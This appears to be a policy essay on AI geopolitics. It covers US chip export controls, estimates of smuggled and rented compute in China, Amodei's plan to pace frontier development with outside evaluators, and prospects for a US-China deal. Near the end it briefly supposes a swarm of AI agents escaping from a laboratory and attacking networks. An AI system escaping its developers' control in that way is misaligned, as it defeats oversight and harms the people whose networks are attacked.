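The EU's carbon border charge requires no help from foreign governments. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 importers only had to report the emissions from making these goods. For goods imported since January 2026, they must also buy certificates at the EU's carbon price, less any carbon price already paid abroad. The first certificates go on sale in February 2027, so importers have not yet paid for goods imported in 2026.

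The charge grows as the EU withdraws free permits from its own factories. In 2026 an importer gets an allowance equal to 97.5 percent of a benchmark. If the benchmark for a tonne of steel is 1.265 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a foreign mill emits 2 tonnes, the importer owes certificates for

2 − (0.975 × 1.265) ≈ 0.77 tonnes

At €75.36 a tonne, this costs the importer about €58. The charge on steel from a mill that matched the benchmark would be only €2.38. The charge therefore already gives dirty mills a reason to improve, although it barely affects average ones.

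The effects of Europe's border carbon charge will take years to measure, so the best evidence still comes from simulations, in which such charges cut average leakage from 14 to 6 percent. Some governments have begun to price carbon themselves, which lets them keep revenue that would otherwise go to Europe. Turkey passed a law in July 2025 to create a carbon market, and China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium that year. But China had been planning its expansion for years, so the European charge does not fully explain it.

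Exporters may also respond without cutting any emissions. Suppose a steelmaker has one clean mill and three dirty ones, each making 10 million tonnes a year, and sells 8 million tonnes in Europe. It can supply Europe entirely from the clean mill and send the dirty steel to other customers. Economists call this resource shuffling. An AI developer could do much the same by selling Europe a carefully audited model while using a riskier one for its own research.

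### Keeping chips from rivals

American export controls on AI chips aim to stop China from expanding, whether or not it wants access to American customers. In the replacement formula, the controls lower *e*, the ease with which rivals can expand.

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, even if the chips are made in Taiwan, because their design and manufacture depend on American technology. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands also restrict exports of the machines that China would need to make equally good chips itself.

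Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. With that 10 percent as China's market share and *d* = 1, Chinese developers would replace about 17 percent of what American developers gave up if they could expand easily (*e* = 2), but only 2 percent if they were short of chips (*e* = 0.2). This is a rough illustration, because a country's share of new computing power is not the same as its share of sales.

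The low figure is realistic only if the controls work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates where Chinese companies get their computing. It measures the total in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022.

| Source of China's computing | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
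| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| All sources | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Export controls on chips have kept China far behind, but China has still gotten around them on a large scale. It has about an eighth of the world's AI computing, and more than half of that comes from smuggled or rented chips.

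### Smuggling and remote access

Smuggling estimates are uncertain because successful smugglers leave few records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods. The first adds up cases from indictments and news reports, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one trades. Together they give a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

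These estimates are higher than earlier ones. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000, or about a tenth of China's training capacity. Smuggling grew in 2025 partly because the US government banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

Trade records suggest a large illegal trade. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, values Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion and says its owners may have ties to China. The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist in November 2026. According to Rhodium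 Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, reports had already shown that the decision had stalled for months.

Renting chips abroad was mostly legal until that month. A training run doesn't need a fast connection to China once the data has arrived, as the engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia showed. This weakens ChinaTalk's argument that communication delays would probably prevent Chinese developers from using distant data centres for very large training runs.

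The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, released a new rule days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires anyone supplying advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's power. One H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing the chips among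 them.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. If the government enforces this, China could lose much of its largest source of computing. But whether the rule applies depends partly on what the supplier knows, so a Chinese developer that rents through a convincing front company may still avoid it.

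### Permitted sales and Chinese substitutes

The United States also now allows the sale to China of some chips that it once banned. In January 2026 it began considering, case by case, licences for Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that more than 879,000 chips were approved between December 2025 and May 2026. The chips are listed as approved but not shipped, so the records don't show how many reached China.

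The Chinese government was itself holding back purchases. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the government had let ByteDance and Tencent import limited numbers of H200 chips. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

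Beijing wants Chinese developers to buy Chinese chips, but China doesn't yet have enough good ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the performance of an Nvidia H100. The 1.5 million chips would provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million from Nvidia.

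Huawei's chip production is limited mainly by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile this year. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similar conclusion even with generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make.

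### Do the controls defeat themselves?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, has argued that tighter controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner, and that selling it chips would keep it dependent on the United States. He had a commercial interest in these sales, but the argument is reasonable, since Chinese companies will invest more in local chips if they can't buy better ones.

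We can check how much this would matter using Rhodium Group's scenarios, which estimate how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies, counting chips those companies rent abroad as theirs.

| American policy | Peak or level in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow supervised access and sales | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
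| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Suppose Huang is completely right that strict controls make Chinese production grow fast and looser ones keep it slow. The United States would then have about a fivefold advantage in 2030 under either policy, and strict controls would still have given it a larger advantage than looser ones in the years before. Strict controls would look worse after 2030 if China by then had a strong industry that no longer needed American suppliers. But a country that wants to slow down in the next few years would still have reason to enforce controls strictly.

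Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones even though Chinese developers have much less computing power, which is a harder problem for supporters of the controls. The controls therefore seem better at stopping China from overtaking the United States than at keeping it far behind. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect an American slowdown to let China win misread China's capabilities. The chip figures support this argument, provided the United States stops most of the smuggling and remote access.

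### Amodei's plan and its critics

Amodei wants to combine chip controls with restraint at home. His September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law hinders this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

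In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on both how fast AI improves itself and the overall pace. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, testers could block a company from training or releasing a model. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.

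Anthropic has started a smaller version on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If every American developer delayed training by six weeks, the country would lose about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead. One company's delay reduces that lead by much less.

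Amodei expects some of them to follow. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from someone who benefits if people believe it. Six companies did accept outside audits in the White House accord, less than three weeks after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, but the summer's incidents probably influenced them more than Anthropic's example did.

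Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition can produce a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic, which is proposing the slowdown, is also winning the AI race. This is a good reason for a government, rather than Anthropic, to set the limits and choose the evaluators, but it has less bearing on whether a slowdown would work.

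China's objection is more serious because the last step needs China's cooperation. Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry replied that his essay was more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei accepts that a slowdown needs China's help while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

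The two parts of Amodei's plan are in tension. Chip controls make it safer for the United States to slow down without China, but they give China a reason to see any proposal for a joint slowdown as an attempt to keep it behind.

### Could the United States and China make a deal?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and Simon Goldstein try to turn this tension into bargaining power. They argue that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to throttle trade if China refuses a deal that restrains both sides. China could then avoid the restrictions by cooperating, whereas Amodei wants to keep them in place while the two sides talk.

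A threat like this works only if China believes that Washington would carry it out if China refused and hold back if China cooperated. The second may be harder to believe, because many American politicians want strict chip controls whatever China does. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases also suggest that it would give up less for access to American chips than Washington might hope.

China can make threats too. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for products from electric motors to chipmaking machines. It suspended the controls after Trump and Xi reached a truce. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep the United States from committing fully to strict controls. Restricting trade to get a slowdown could lead both countries to cut each other off without either slowing down.

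Any deal would also need a way to detect cheating, though not a perfect one. Suppose both countries agree to work at half speed and one secretly continues at full speed. The cheater gains half a month of progress for every month it goes unnoticed, so it gains two months if the other side takes four months to find out. If the United States began with a six-month lead and China cheated, the United States would still be four months ahead. If the United States cheated, its lead would grow to eight months. A long American lead therefore makes the deal safer for the United States but less attractive to China. These figures assume steady progress, and two months at full speed might be worth much more if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors.

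The American and Chinese governments have begun with something easier, the incident hotline they agreed on at their leaders' September meeting. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of that meeting's agenda. Even if neither country slowed its AI development, a quick warning that a swarm of AI agents had escaped from a laboratory could help the other protect its networks and make it less likely to mistake the attack for a deliberate one.

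The hotline works only if a government admits an embarrassing failure to its main rival and the rival answers. Earlier channels have failed because the rival did not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, and China declined.
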